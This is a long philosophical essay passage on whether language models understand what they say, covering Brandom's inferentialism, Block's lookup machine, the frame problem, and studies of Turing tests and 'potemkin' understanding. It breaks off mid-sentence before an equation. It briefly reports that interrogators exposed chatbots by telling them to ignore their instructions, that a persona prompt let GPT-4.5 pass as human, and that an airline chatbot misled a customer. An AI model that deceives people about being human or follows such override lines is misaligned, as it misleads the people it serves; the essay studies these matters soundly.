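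*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One way to develop this idea is to look at behaviour beyond the typed words. If the machine prints "I can smell burning", it will do so whether or not the building is on fire. But Block thinks programmers could in principle also list a robot's possible inputs and movements, so a behaviourist would have to find a difference that no such list could remove.

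Behaviour doesn't logically guarantee understanding, but it can be very strong evidence of it in a machine that could actually exist, as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" (2007). Such a machine would be too small to store a reply for every possible conversation. If it replies sensibly wherever the judge takes the conversation, it must be working out many of its replies from something more general.

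The same goes for language models. A training text of ten trillion words has only about 10¹³ places where a 100-word string could begin, while there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings. So unless a long exchange is very commonplace, the text almost certainly doesn't contain it. But many exchanges are commonplace, and Block suggests that a modest number of stored replies together with some verbal tricks might do as well as most people in a real test. A conversation is therefore good evidence only if the judge raises something that nobody could have prepared for.

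### Brandom's verdict

In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, the third of his Locke lectures, Brandom (2007) sides with Turing. He writes that there is "just no point" in denying that a machine is really talking if nobody can tell it from other speakers, however long the conversation lasts and whatever it is about. He holds that talking is thinking out loud, so the machine would be thinking too. He means this to apply to sapience, not sentience. A heart valve and a valve in a water pipe are both valves because of the job they do, and Brandom finds this kind of explanation more promising for beliefs than for pains.

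He doesn't conclude that thinking is computation. A computer that simulates a forest fire burns nothing, and he says we would need a special reason to believe that a computer simulating thinking must really think. The usual reason is the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, which he considers controversial and in need of a good deal of argument. He accepts the Turing test without accepting that theory. He also doubts, for other reasons, that an algorithm could build the ability to talk out of simpler abilities.

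His verdict on the Turing test seems at first to conflict with his view that commitments are not patterns of behaviour. A machine could match everything Ana tends to say, but that alone wouldn't make its words commitments.

The two views are compatible. Ben treats Ana as someone who makes claims because she answers when he challenges her and concedes when he tells her about the lamps. If a machine did the same, he would have the same grounds to keep score for it, and refusing would be a double standard. The machine would have its status because people held it to what it said, and they would do so because of how it behaved. This explains why Brandom says there would be no *point* in refusing, rather than that refusing would be a contradiction.

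But people hold each other to what they say long after a conversation ends. If Ben had lied about the lamps, Ana would trust him less the next week, and the shop might dismiss him. A program that starts every conversation afresh has no reputation to lose. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom the airline's chatbot had misled about refunds. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and attributed the commitment to the airline.

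Block's machine is also awkward for Brandom, because for an hour it would answer Ben exactly as a person would. Brandom could say that it fails his condition about length, since it has nothing to say after the hour. Block replies that the programmers could prepare for any fixed length, and that people don't go on for ever either. Brandom might do better to say that the programmers did all the reasoning, so the commitments are theirs, just as the promises in a letter belong to the person who wrote it. But a scorekeeper can say that only if he knows how the machine works, so the conversation alone no longer settles whether the commitments are the machine's. Brandom's verdict is easier to defend as a policy towards machines we might actually meet.

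### Judges and chatbots

No experiment comes near an unlimited conversation on every subject. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's five-minute limit. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program on a split screen, then said which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

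They tested three language models and ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA picks out words such as "father" from what someone types and builds a stock reply around them. They tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 with two versions of the instructions. The short version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The long version also gave it the persona of a shy nineteen-year-old who likes video games, never ends a sentence with a full stop, uses some slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world.

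The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human:

| Program | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

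With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat its human opponents nearly three times out of four, easily meeting Turing's prediction. The interrogators probably weren't just guessing, because they could usually tell ELIZA from a person.

But the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, and it probably didn't double the model's understanding, since the network and its weights were the same in both versions. The persona changed how the model wrote and how much it said, and messages of four words gave the interrogators little to judge. The interrogators also hardly tested its reasoning. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the witness's writing style, and some judged ELIZA to be the human because they didn't expect a program to be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike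 a system seems and doesn't directly test intelligence. They also point out that superficial tricks can't explain everything, since the model had to seem more human than a human in the same game.

The interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried to override the program's instructions, such as by telling it to ignore everything it had been told. They also did well when they picked as the human a witness who didn't know something an AI would know. These methods are good for detecting machines, but they would also detect one that understood every word, just as adding correctly would have exposed Turing's machine.

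*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) later tested whether the machine would be easier to detect in a smaller language and culture. Judges played 36 games in Finnish, and their final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model thus met a preregistered criterion for passing, although the experimenters had expected Finnish to make imitation harder. There was no sign that it depended on American small talk. With so few games, however, the result is compatible with judges who, in the long run, would be right about twice as often as they were wrong.

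### Defining a concept and using it

School examinations test understanding more directly, and developers often give them to language models. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask why an examination can measure a person's understanding. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get all her haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal her mistake. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and examiners know most of them. A model might misunderstand haiku in a way no person has, and the same questions might not reveal it.

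Mancoridis and colleagues state this precisely. An interpretation of a concept is a function, f, that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Call the correct interpretation f\*. A set of questions, S, is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which the following holds of every interpretation that people actually have:

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation differs from f\*. The name comes from the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

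"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test in which seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 per cent of the time when producing an example and 40 per cent when editing one. When they had to say whether something was an example, the reported error rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, which corresponds to about 27 or 28 wrong answers in a hundred. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then wrote lines that didn't rhyme in this way and, when asked, said that they didn't rhyme.

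On Brandom's account, a scorekeeper would find GPT-4o's commitments incompatible. The model offered the lines as an example of ABAB, but it also accepted two claims that together entail that the lines were not ABAB. It lacked a practical grasp of what follows from its own definition, and Brandom counts such a grasp as part of understanding the content.

But a correct definition is not a very good test of understanding, even for people. Skemp would have expected many pupils to recite one without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues considered this and simulated a stricter test that also required some correct answers about examples. A model that passed the stricter test was only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right. To show that the tasks were not just too hard, they give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, though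 a human control group would have been more convincing.

They also tested whether models were consistent. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query to classify what it had produced. On the scale where 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself almost a third of the time. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed about half of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent nearly all the time and still misapply a concept.

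In a more automated test, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had already got right, answered them and graded its answers. One version of Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. Across all the models, the grades conflicted with the models' own answers about 31 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but anyone could repeat the tests.

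### Can a machine game the test?

Looking for consciousness in a language model runs into what the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem. A model may produce signs of consciousness only because people do, and the signs then lose their value as evidence. Language models have trained on enormous amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, and on research about which signs to look for. An injured animal has not learned from such text, so when it tends its wound, or gives up food to avoid a shock, that is some evidence that it feels pain. In "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto" (2026), Birch expects millions of users to mistake mimicry for a humanlike mind, but he also takes seriously the possibility that AI could be conscious in a very alien way. Eric Schwitzgebel gives a chapter of *AI and Consciousness* (2025) to a related "mimicry argument".

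The gaming problem applies only partly to understanding. A program can print "that hurts" without being in pain, but it is much harder to imitate good reasoning on new subjects without reasoning well. Someone who "pretends" to prove a new theorem and produces a valid proof has proved it. If Brandom is right that grasping a concept consists in mastering inferences that involve it, then a system that imitates this mastery perfectly, over an unlimited range, has the mastery and so grasps the concept. Searle thinks understanding is something more than this mastery, so for him the gaming problem is as serious for understanding as it is for pain.

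However, any particular test covers only a limited range, which a model can game. Correct definitions of "haiku" must appear thousands of times in a model's training text, so producing one is weak evidence that the model can use the concept. Remarks such as "Oh, I see why that follows" are even weaker evidence. Gaming is probably worst in tests of whether a model understands the process of solving a problem, because people have written countless accounts of how they solved problems, and a model can produce a plausible one whatever it actually did. Asking models about their own states raises a similar difficulty.

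People can also be too suspicious. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use the term "performance-existence fallacy" for treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no linguistic or cognitive capacities. Small children give irrelevant answers, make things up and refuse to reply because an imaginary friend told them not to, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans can't have minds because humans don't remember what happened 742 days ago.

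Poor performance can be evidence of a missing capacity, though the aliens are certainly being unfair to us. Five wrong answers about exterior angles were good evidence that Skemp's schoolboy didn't know why his method worked. With small children, we have a great deal of other evidence that outweighs the silly answers. The potemkin results are good evidence that those models had a patchy grasp of rhyme schemes and the other concepts in the test, but citing them to show that the models understood nothing at all would be committing the fallacy.

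### Harder tests, and looking inside

A system should not be able to pass a good test of understanding from memory or by its manner of speaking. Suppose a tester makes up a new verse form with four lines, in which the last line must name an animal mentioned in the first and no line may contain a colour. She explains the form to a model and asks it to write a poem, then to judge whether other poems follow the rules and fix those that don't. These steps are the potemkin test, applied to a concept that can't be in any model's training text. Next, she changes the rule about colours and asks which of its earlier verdicts the model would change. Finally, she uses a bad argument to try to talk it out of a correct verdict.

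The changes and challenges matter most, because they show whether the model treats one claim as a reason for another, as Ana did when she heard about the lamps. The tester should use many cases and reword them, in case something in the wording gives the answer away. She should also give the same test to people, since otherwise she won't know which mistakes are peculiar to machines. If a model did as well as careful people on such tests, there would be a strong case that it understands the content and grasps, in practice, how one claim supports another.

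Looking inside a system can help when its behaviour fits two explanations. Two programs might give the same answers to a thousand questions about wet streets, one by looking them up in a table and the other by combining stored information about rain, lorries and burst pipes. Changing one entry in the table would change one answer, but changing what the second program had stored about lorries would change every answer that depended on lorries, including answers to questions nobody had asked yet. An engineer could use such changes to find out whether good answers were memorised, without relying on the program's own account.

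A language model is much harder to inspect than either program, because its information is spread over billions of unlabeled weights. Cappelen and Dever argue that inspecting a model can't reveal its mental states at all, and Searle wouldn't accept any program, however it worked, as proof of understanding. But most people who suspect a model of parroting its training text are making a claim about how it gets its answers, and inspection can show whether they are right about a particular answer.

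## Building a speaker out of simpler abilities

In a 2006 Oxford lecture, published in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Robert Brandom accepts that a machine would really be talking if nobody could tell it from a person, however long they talked to it. But he doubts that an algorithm could produce the ability to talk from simpler abilities. An algorithm is a procedure that specifies each step exactly, including what to do next depending on the result. Computers run algorithms, so his doubt seems to count against any computer that might pass his test.

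### From symbols to abilities

Early research on artificial intelligence often treated the mind as a program and the brain as the machine that runs it. Thomas Hobbes had said in the seventeenth century that reasoning is "but reckoning". But reasoning with symbols depends on what they mean, and the laws of physics don't involve meanings, so it was hard to see how a machine's operations could depend on them. The usual answer goes back to Descartes. The equation x² + y² = 25 is a row of marks, but someone who manipulates it by the rules of algebra gets true results about a circle. Likewise, if a machine follows the right rules for the marks, its results will fit what the marks mean.

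John Searle and others replied that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't understanding. Hubert Dreyfus objected that nobody could write down as rules all the practical skill people use in everyday life. Brandom thinks the dispute about symbols distracts from the better question of whether we can break a given ability down into simpler abilities and a recipe for combining them.

His example is long division. To divide 846 by 18, a pupil looks for the largest multiple of 18 that fits into 84. She tries 5 × 18, but 90 is too big, so she uses 4 × 18, which is 72. She subtracts 72 from 84 to get 12, brings down the 6 to make 126, and finds that 7 × 18 is exactly 126. The answer is 47. She has only multiplied, subtracted and followed instructions about what to do next, and she could have learnt to multiply and subtract without learning to divide.

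Other abilities may not be made up of simpler ones. Brandom doesn't wiggle his index finger *by* doing something else, and if he couldn't do it, no recipe would help. He leaves open whether riding a bicycle can be broken down into simpler abilities, since only investigation could tell us.

He then asks the same question about talking. It would be trivial to say that we can build the ability to talk from some set of abilities, because the set might already include talking. So he adds a restriction. An "autonomous discursive practice" is a use of language that someone could engage in without engaging in any other. What Brandom calls "pragmatic AI" is the claim that there is a set of practices or abilities that meets two conditions:

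1. An algorithm can elaborate the set into the ability to engage in an autonomous discursive practice.
2. For every member of the set, it makes sense to suppose that something has it without engaging in any autonomous discursive practice.

The claim that a speaker can be built out of simpler abilities is a version of AI-functionalism, the view that running the right program would be enough to make something a language user. On this version, thinking need not be symbol manipulation, and Dreyfus's objection doesn't apply, because the simpler abilities can be practical skills that nobody has put into words. Brandom's recipe for "if" doesn't show that the claim is true, since the villagers who learn the word can already talk.

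### Fridgeons

Brandom says he has no "knock-down argument" against pragmatic AI. The best candidate he can think of for an ability that resists the treatment is revising one's beliefs. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who can talk can tell, at least to some extent, what difference accepting a new claim makes to the other claims she accepts.
2. That difference depends on what else she accepts. So for each inference she draws, she must be able to tell in practice which further claims would defeat it and which would not.
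3. Language lets her describe indefinitely many relations between things, so any change in one thing changes some property of everything else.
4. She can't check all these changes, and she can't rule any of them out for good, because each could matter to some inference. So she must be able to ignore the ones that don't matter to the inference at hand.
5. Nobody can ignore what they could not attend to, and only language users can attend to most of these properties.
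6. So no creature without language has this ability to ignore things, and there is no reason to expect an algorithm to build it from abilities that such creatures do have.

His main example comes from Jerry Fodor, who defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. When the fridge switches on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, including those in the floor under your feet. It would be a mistake to stop and ask whether the floor will still hold you. Similarly, a death in Utah might mean your eyes are now the same colour as those of the oldest person in Provo, but you can still expect to see better with your glasses on.

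Fridgeons can matter, so it would be a mistake to put them on a list of things that never do. Suppose the street-cleaning lorry sets off automatically whenever Fodor's fridge switches on. If someone tells you that the paving stones are made of fridgeons, you have a reason to doubt that the wet street means rain.

Computer scientists call a version of this difficulty the frame problem. A program that learns something new has to work out which of its other beliefs to change without checking every one. Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A inteligência artificial como metavocabulário pragmático em Robert Brandom*, show how quickly explicit rules need exceptions. Alan and Beto are colleagues in a bar after work, so Alan may suggest a beer. But he shouldn't if they are going back to work, unless the work is easy. He also shouldn't if Beto has just given up drinking, though Beto may say that he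 is happy with water while Alan has a beer. The programmer could keep adding rules forever. A separate set of rules for each kind of situation doesn't help much, because the program would first have to work out which kind of situation it was in.

The weak point in Brandom's argument is the last step. Even if he is right that no creature without language can ignore irrelevant properties, such as being a fridgeon, it doesn't follow that we can't assemble that ability from things such a creature can do. Someone who knows only how to multiply and subtract can't work out that 846 divided by 18 is 47, but she can once she is given the recipe for long division. Brandom needs a further reason to think that ignoring irrelevant properties isn't like division, and in a footnote he says only that we have "no idea at all" how the construction would go. That was a fair description of what was known at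 the time, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about what algorithms can do.

### What a lioness ignores

In *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments*, Schaefer (2011) notices this gap but mainly disputes the claim that only language users have to ignore so much. He thinks animals face much the same problem and cope with it.

A lioness has learnt that pouncing on a young animal is a good way to get food. If she notices that its parents are adult elephants, she stays where she is. Schaefer compares this to new information defeating an inference. Since the lioness can combine her movements and what she notices in endless ways, there is no fixed limit on what could count for or against pouncing. A pet dog may learn that it mustn't lie on the bed, that nobody will punish it when its owner is out, and that the slam of a certain car door means its owner is back.

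A lioness stalking a zebra doesn't consider turning round three times, or whether the pebble by her paw is smaller than the zebra. She *could* attend to such things, because a circus could train her to turn in circles for food. Schaefer says that most people, similarly, could think about fridgeons but never do until they take a philosophy class. If animals can already ignore what is irrelevant, a functionalist may include the way they do it among the simpler abilities from which to build a speaker.

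Brandom could reply that a lioness can respond only to things she can sense, or to combinations of them, so she could not be trained to respond to whether something is made of fridgeons. Schaefer admits that animals lack our concepts, but he thinks the two problems are similar enough that the same abilities can deal with both.

He also suggests that people don't need a special ability to ignore things. Fridgeons don't occur to someone crossing a room, because of her upbringing, interests and biology, so she doesn't have to consider and dismiss them. He thinks philosophers find this hard to accept because they want a reasoner to have a good reason for leaving each thing out. Brandom can't easily insist on that, since on his own account reasoning rests on practical skills that nobody has to justify first.

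This seems right, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. Not thinking about fridgeons isn't enough, since a stone doesn't think about them either. A speaker also has to think of the lorry when it matters. Schaefer doesn't explain how people do that, and he says his approach doesn't solve this "very difficult question". He does give good reasons to think that talking isn't the only ability that requires such selectivity. That weakens Brandom's case for pessimism, but it doesn't show that a speaker could be built out of simpler abilities.

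### Learning without a recipe

Brandom considers an obvious objection to his argument. Babies who can't talk grow into people who can, and our distant ancestors made the same change. If the ability to talk couldn't be built out of abilities that creatures without language have, this would look like magic.

He answers that people can also get from one ability to another by what he calls elaboration by training. Perhaps people who can draw realistic horses can learn to draw realistic people. It may simply be a fact about human beings that practice gets them from one to the other. It doesn't follow that we could list some basic skills and a recipe for combining them to draw a good likeness of a friend.

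We can say exactly and in advance what a learner needs, besides the simpler abilities, to follow an algorithm. She must be able to carry out steps in order and choose each one according to the result of the last, and we know how to build machines that do this. We can't do the same for training. What enables someone to learn to catch a ball by practising depends on her body and her history, and a different animal might practise for ever without success. Brandom thinks we can find out whether an algorithm works by reasoning alone, but we have to try a course of training to find out whether it does.

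He finds this idea throughout Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. For example, people who can use names for other people catch on to using them for rivers, and people who can talk about having gold in their teeth catch on to talking about having pains in their teeth. Nobody gives them a rule for this, and creatures with other habits might not have caught on.

Brandom describes training as a loop in which the trainer presents something, the learner responds, the trainer reacts, and the learner becomes disposed to respond differently next time. Sometimes the trainer follows an algorithm. If pupils can count, teachers can get all of them to add by following a sequence of lessons and tests, with different exercises for different mistakes. Experts told Brandom that no such sequence yet exists for subtraction, and that how to teach fractions remains a mystery. But even a perfect sequence would be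 an algorithm for the teacher, and wouldn't describe what the pupil does when she adds.

Perini-Santos and Barth compare elaboration by training with machine learning. The two are closely similar, since pretraining also changes a language model step by step in response to its errors. The same procedure produces different abilities when the text is different, so we can't tell what abilities a model has by looking at the steps of its training. We can't tell by looking at its weights either, because they are only a very long list of numbers. Perini-Santos and Barth conclude that this kind of training doesn't provide what Brandom wanted from an algorithm, a description of simpler abilities that explains the more complex one.

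They also deny that neural networks solve the frame problem, and say that in a network it becomes the problem of which information should go where. They mention image classifiers that learnt to recognise elephants by skin texture and so could miss an elephant in silhouette. Developers can make a network give more weight to shape, but that fixes only one case.

The elephants show that a network can learn to attend to the wrong thing. People do this too, and Brandom requires only an ability that is "fallible and incomplete". Perini-Santos and Barth add that networks tend to be limited to particular subjects. They count the GPT language models among these because the models learn only how words are distributed. But a model that learns this from text on all kinds of subjects may have to learn a good deal about what is relevant to what, since that affects which words come next. The description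 of its training doesn't settle whether it does, so we would have to examine the finished model.

### A speaker made of arithmetic

Brandom contrasts training with algorithms, but a language model involves both. Training produces the weights. The finished model then runs an algorithm that turns a text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the results and applies a few fixed functions, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token. A random number usually determines which token comes next. A clerk with a calculator, the list of weights and unlimited time could do all of this without knowing the language of the text. The clerk can already talk, but the same arithmetic can be done by a chip that can't, using switches that are reliably disposed to respond to voltages, much as a thermostat is to temperature.

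So every basic step in a language model meets Brandom's second condition. If a model could also converse competently without limit, then by Brandom's standard it would be talking, which would meet the first condition. We would then have an algorithm that builds a speaker out of abilities that non-speakers have, even if nobody understood why it worked.

The following three claims therefore can't all be true:

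- Anything that nobody could tell from a speaker, in conversation of any length on any subject, is really talking.
- Some language model could pass that test.
- No algorithm can build the ability to talk from the abilities of non-speakers.

Searle would give up the claim about conversation. He could accept everything about the arithmetic and still say that the model, like the man in his room, understands nothing.

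A functionalist would reject the claim that no algorithm can build a speaker out of simpler abilities. Schaefer would reject it because animals already manage something much like the selectivity a speaker needs, so Brandom was wrong to reserve that selectivity for language users. Another functionalist could accept that only language users have it, but deny that this shows what simpler abilities can do in combination.

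Brandom accepts the claim about conversation, so he has to give up one of the other two. He could deny that any language model will ever pass. No experiment refutes him, since none has come near an unlimited conversation. But his argument would then be a risky prediction about engineering. Current models can usually say what follows when someone adds that a lorry has gone past, which is a small case of the ability he thought would be hard to build. He would lose less by giving up the claim about algorithms, because he offered it as grounds for pessimism, not as a proof.

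He might say that a model's real abilities are in its weights, which already contain the skill of the people who wrote the training text. Something like this is true of Ned Block's machine, which looks up a stored reply to everything a judge might type. Looking up a reply requires no grasp of language, so the machine's ability to converse can be broken down into simple abilities, but only because its programmers had already decided what was relevant in every possible conversation. If a language model worked like that, breaking its abilities down into simpler ones would not explain its competence.

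The example of the lorry that starts with the fridge suggests a way to test whether a model can sort relevant from irrelevant properties itself. The tester would need a new word, because philosophers have written about fridgeons since 1987 and the model's training text may include their work. Suppose she calls a thing "plonk" if the church clock in her village is striking. She tells the model that the street is wet all over and has just become plonk, and asks whether it has rained. The model should ignore the new property. She then adds that the cleaning lorry always finishes its round as the clock strikes, which should make the model less sure that it has rained. Since nobody who wrote the training text had decided whether being plonk was relevant to rain, a model that did well on many varied cases like this would be doing the sorting itself, even if it had learnt how from people.

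On Brandom's account, a machine that could keep doing this would understand the content of what it said and have a practical grasp of which claims support which, though none of its parts would understand anything. That would not mean it understood the process that produced its words. The pupil who learnt long division from a recipe can list her steps because she knew what she was doing at each one. But a model made of multiplications needn't know that it multiplies, just as Ana needn't know about her neurons to say that a vase is red.

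We can't tell from conversation alone whether the ability to talk is made up of simpler parts. For example, a pupil who answers "47" may have worked it out or remembered it. With a computer, we know the parts because engineers built them in, so we need conversation only to find out what they can do together.

The functionalist's victory would still be disappointing, because Brandom was interested in pragmatic AI as a way to explain how *saying* something arises from simpler kinds of *doing*. The weights specify the doing completely, but they don't explain how the machine tells what matters. That would require a description at a level between the arithmetic and the conversation, such as an account of how the model represents a lorry and connects it with wet streets. Brandom's two conditions don't require such a description, so his larger question could remain unanswered even if a machine met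 them.

### Brandom on artificial sapience

In July 2018, before language models could hold much of a conversation, Frápolli and Wischin asked Brandom in an interview whether neural networks could have conceptual content (*From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI*, 2019). He answered that he saw no reason in principle why computers could not be "discursive creatures". He separates sapience from sentience, so he doesn't think being non-biological rules computers out.

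This answer fits badly with a strong reading of his argument about belief revision. If no algorithm could build a speaker from simple parts, then no ordinary computer could be one. By 2018 he was calling the difficulty the biggest "technical challenge" and connecting it with the fact that new information can spoil a good inference. He was impressed by neural networks but said it "remains to be seen" whether they suit this problem.

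He also distinguished two things that computers might do. They might join our practice and use words to which people have already given meaning, or a group of them might give meaning to the messages they send each other, without our help. He thought the second would be much harder, but saw no reason in principle against either. Language models have learnt their words from human text, so even a thousand of them talking to each other in English would not have founded a practice of their own.

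In one sense, membership in our community comes in degrees. Brandom described computers as already "second-class members", because we use them for many purposes and treat some as reporters that extend our senses. Full members are also held responsible for what they say. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, asks whether language models can be genuine language users if nobody holds them responsible for what they produce. He says the case that they can depends on their mastering words by following inferential rules, which he thinks a speaker can learn to do only through training.

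Brandom called the line between sapience and everything else sharp and "bright". Creatures are sapient only if they track commitments and entitlements separately and pass both on through inference and testimony. But in his lecture on AI he said that understanding comes in degrees. The two remarks are compatible if a speaker can grasp more or less of what a claim means, while a practice either has this structure or lacks it. If so, a machine might acquire the separate skills gradually but become a speaker only when they work together.

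The preface to Brandom's Dewey lectures, also from 2018, lists the "prospects of artificial sapience in non-sentient (because nonliving) computers" among the topics that his approach might illuminate, but gives no verdict on them. In the lectures he says that artificial intelligence researchers, unlike psychologists, need not consider how any actual organism thinks. They ask which of the abilities we know how to build into artefacts might together yield sapience, which is close to the question behind his two conditions.

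Brandom has made no known statement about large language models, but his recent work bears on a complaint he made in the interview, that we lacked good formal accounts of reasoning that new information can overturn. *Abstracts of Lecture Series and Individual Lectures* (Brandom, 2025) summarises lectures on the logic he developed with Ulf Hlobil, which can state such reasons explicitly. In the lectures, an inference's "range of subjunctive robustness" is the set of additional premises under which it still holds. A reasoner who ignores fridgeons and notices lorries has got this range right. But the logic takes the underlying inferences as given, so it doesn't explain how a person or a machine could learn to tell the good ones from the bad.

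## A chatbot asked for its reasons

Ruth heats her house with a wood stove, which leaves her with a bucket of ash every week. She asks a chatbot, a language model set up to hold conversations, what to do with it. The chatbot tells her that wood ash is good for any bed in the garden. She asks why, and it says that ash contains potassium, which all plants need. Before spreading any, Ruth learns that her neighbour's blueberries turned yellow after he gave them ash last spring, and she tells the chatbot. It replies that it was wrong to say "any bed", because ash makes soil less acidic and blueberries need acidic soil.

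Ruth is imaginary, but the exchange is an ordinary one. She can keep score for the chatbot as Ben did for Ana:

| Move | The chatbot's commitments | Its entitlements |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot says that ash is good for any bed. | "Good for any bed", and so "good for blueberries" and "good for azaleas". | All of these, by default. Ruth may rely on its word. |
| Ruth asks why. | The same. | In doubt until it answers. |
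| The chatbot says that ash contains potassium, which all plants need. | It adds both claims about potassium, and the step from them to "good for any bed". | All of these, since Ruth knows nothing against them yet. |
| Ruth reports what happened next door. | The same. | Only the claims about potassium. Her report rules out "good for any bed". |
| The chatbot takes back "any bed" and explains why. | It drops "good for any bed", keeps the claims about potassium, and adds that ash makes soil less acid and that blueberries need acid soil. | Everything it is still committed to. |

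The chatbot reached the last row, whereas the parrot that says "That's red" would not have got past the first. The chatbot also explained the yellow leaves better than Ruth had.

Ruth also knows that azaleas need acid soil, so on her score the chatbot is now committed to keeping ash off azaleas, though neither of them has mentioned azaleas. If she asks about them and it recommends ash, it has retracted a sentence but not what followed from it. If it advises against ash, and does as well with other plants, she has good evidence that it understands what it said and has a practical grasp of which claims support which others.

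But Ruth filled in the whole table herself. She could have filled in the first row for a gardening leaflet, and nobody thinks the leaflet, rather than its author, undertakes the commitments in it. Unlike a leaflet, the chatbot replies when asked for its reasons, and philosophers who accept Brandom's account disagree about how much that matters.

### Understanding without feeling

Ryan Simonelli takes the chatbot's side in "Sapience without sentience: an inferentialist approach to LLMs", which appeared in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy* in April 2026. Roughly, he argues from three premises:

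1. To have a concept is to have mastered the inferential role of a word.
2. Training on text could in principle be enough for that mastery.
3. The mastery doesn't require sentience.

So a language model could in principle understand what it says without feeling anything.

The first premise is Brandom's view of content, and Searle would reject it. Some of Brandom's followers would accept its wording but deny that it helps show that the chatbot understands. They would say that an inferential role is made of commitments and entitlements, so only something that can take on commitments can master one.

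Suppose a woman has never played chess but can say of any position which moves are legal, which are good and why. She surely understands chess. Perhaps a model could understand claims in the same way without making any. A critic can answer that the woman has made moves in other games, above all in conversation, where people have held her to what she said since she was a child. Every expert anyone has met has taken part in some such practice, so the comparison helps Simonelli less than it first seems to.

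The second premise is hardest to defend for words like "red", which Brandom thinks a speaker must be able to apply on sight. A model trained only on text can't do that, but neither can a blind gardener. She can rely on people who see, and she may know which roses are red, what goes with them and what customers will pay for them. We would hardly say that she doesn't understand the word.

The philosopher Pete Wolfendale makes a similar point about language models, which Belshaw summarises in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. People talk meaningfully about black holes and bowel cancer because they trust experts, though few have dealt with either at first hand. A model trained on what people write may pick up some content from them in the same way. But the blind gardener can ask a friend whether a particular rose is red and plant it accordingly, while a text-only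 model depends on its user to look, as the chatbot depended on Ruth to tell it about the blueberries.

Even if text can be enough in principle, we need something like the azalea question to find out whether a particular model has mastered a particular role.

Brandom accepts the third premise, and Ruth's table doesn't depend on whether the chatbot feels anything. Kublikowski (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, uses Brandom's theory to reach a less favorable conclusion. He thinks the fundamental difference between human and artificial intelligence is consciousness, by which he means awareness of one's own rational activity. This is hard to derive from Brandom's account, on which a speaker can be committed to things she has never noticed. Simonelli worries most about the critics who leave consciousness aside and dispute the chatbot's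 standing.

### Regularities and norms

According to Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, the original article begins from Brandom's view that meaning depends on the practice of giving and asking for reasons. It argues that a language model has learnt which words tend to follow which, so its output conforms to the patterns that people produce when they follow inferential norms, but the model isn't answerable to those norms. It concludes that the model simulates understanding, and that improving the model would only improve the simulation.

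The argument relies on Brandom's objection to regularism. If regular behaviour is never enough to count as following a rule, then no amount of good output shows that a model follows one. That is correct, but it also applies to Ruth. A neuroscientist could describe her speech as a set of regularities in the firing of her neurons, and on Brandom's view no such description would mention a norm. The objection therefore shows that norms have to come from something other than regularities, but not that people have them and chatbots lack them.

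The article needs a further difference between Ruth and the chatbot, and Sambrotta finds it in how each of them learnt to talk.

### Correcting a child and training a model

When a girl says that a whale is a fish and her father corrects her, he judges her remark wrong and, in Sambrotta's account, also treats her as committed to the claim and answerable for it. Sambrotta argues that a model's training contains nothing like this, and that even when people rate the model's answers, the norms it learns are "fundamentally statistical".

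Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explain how the rating works. Developers use people's rankings of different answers to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. For a question x, a preferred answer y₁ and a worse answer y₂, the reward model's error is

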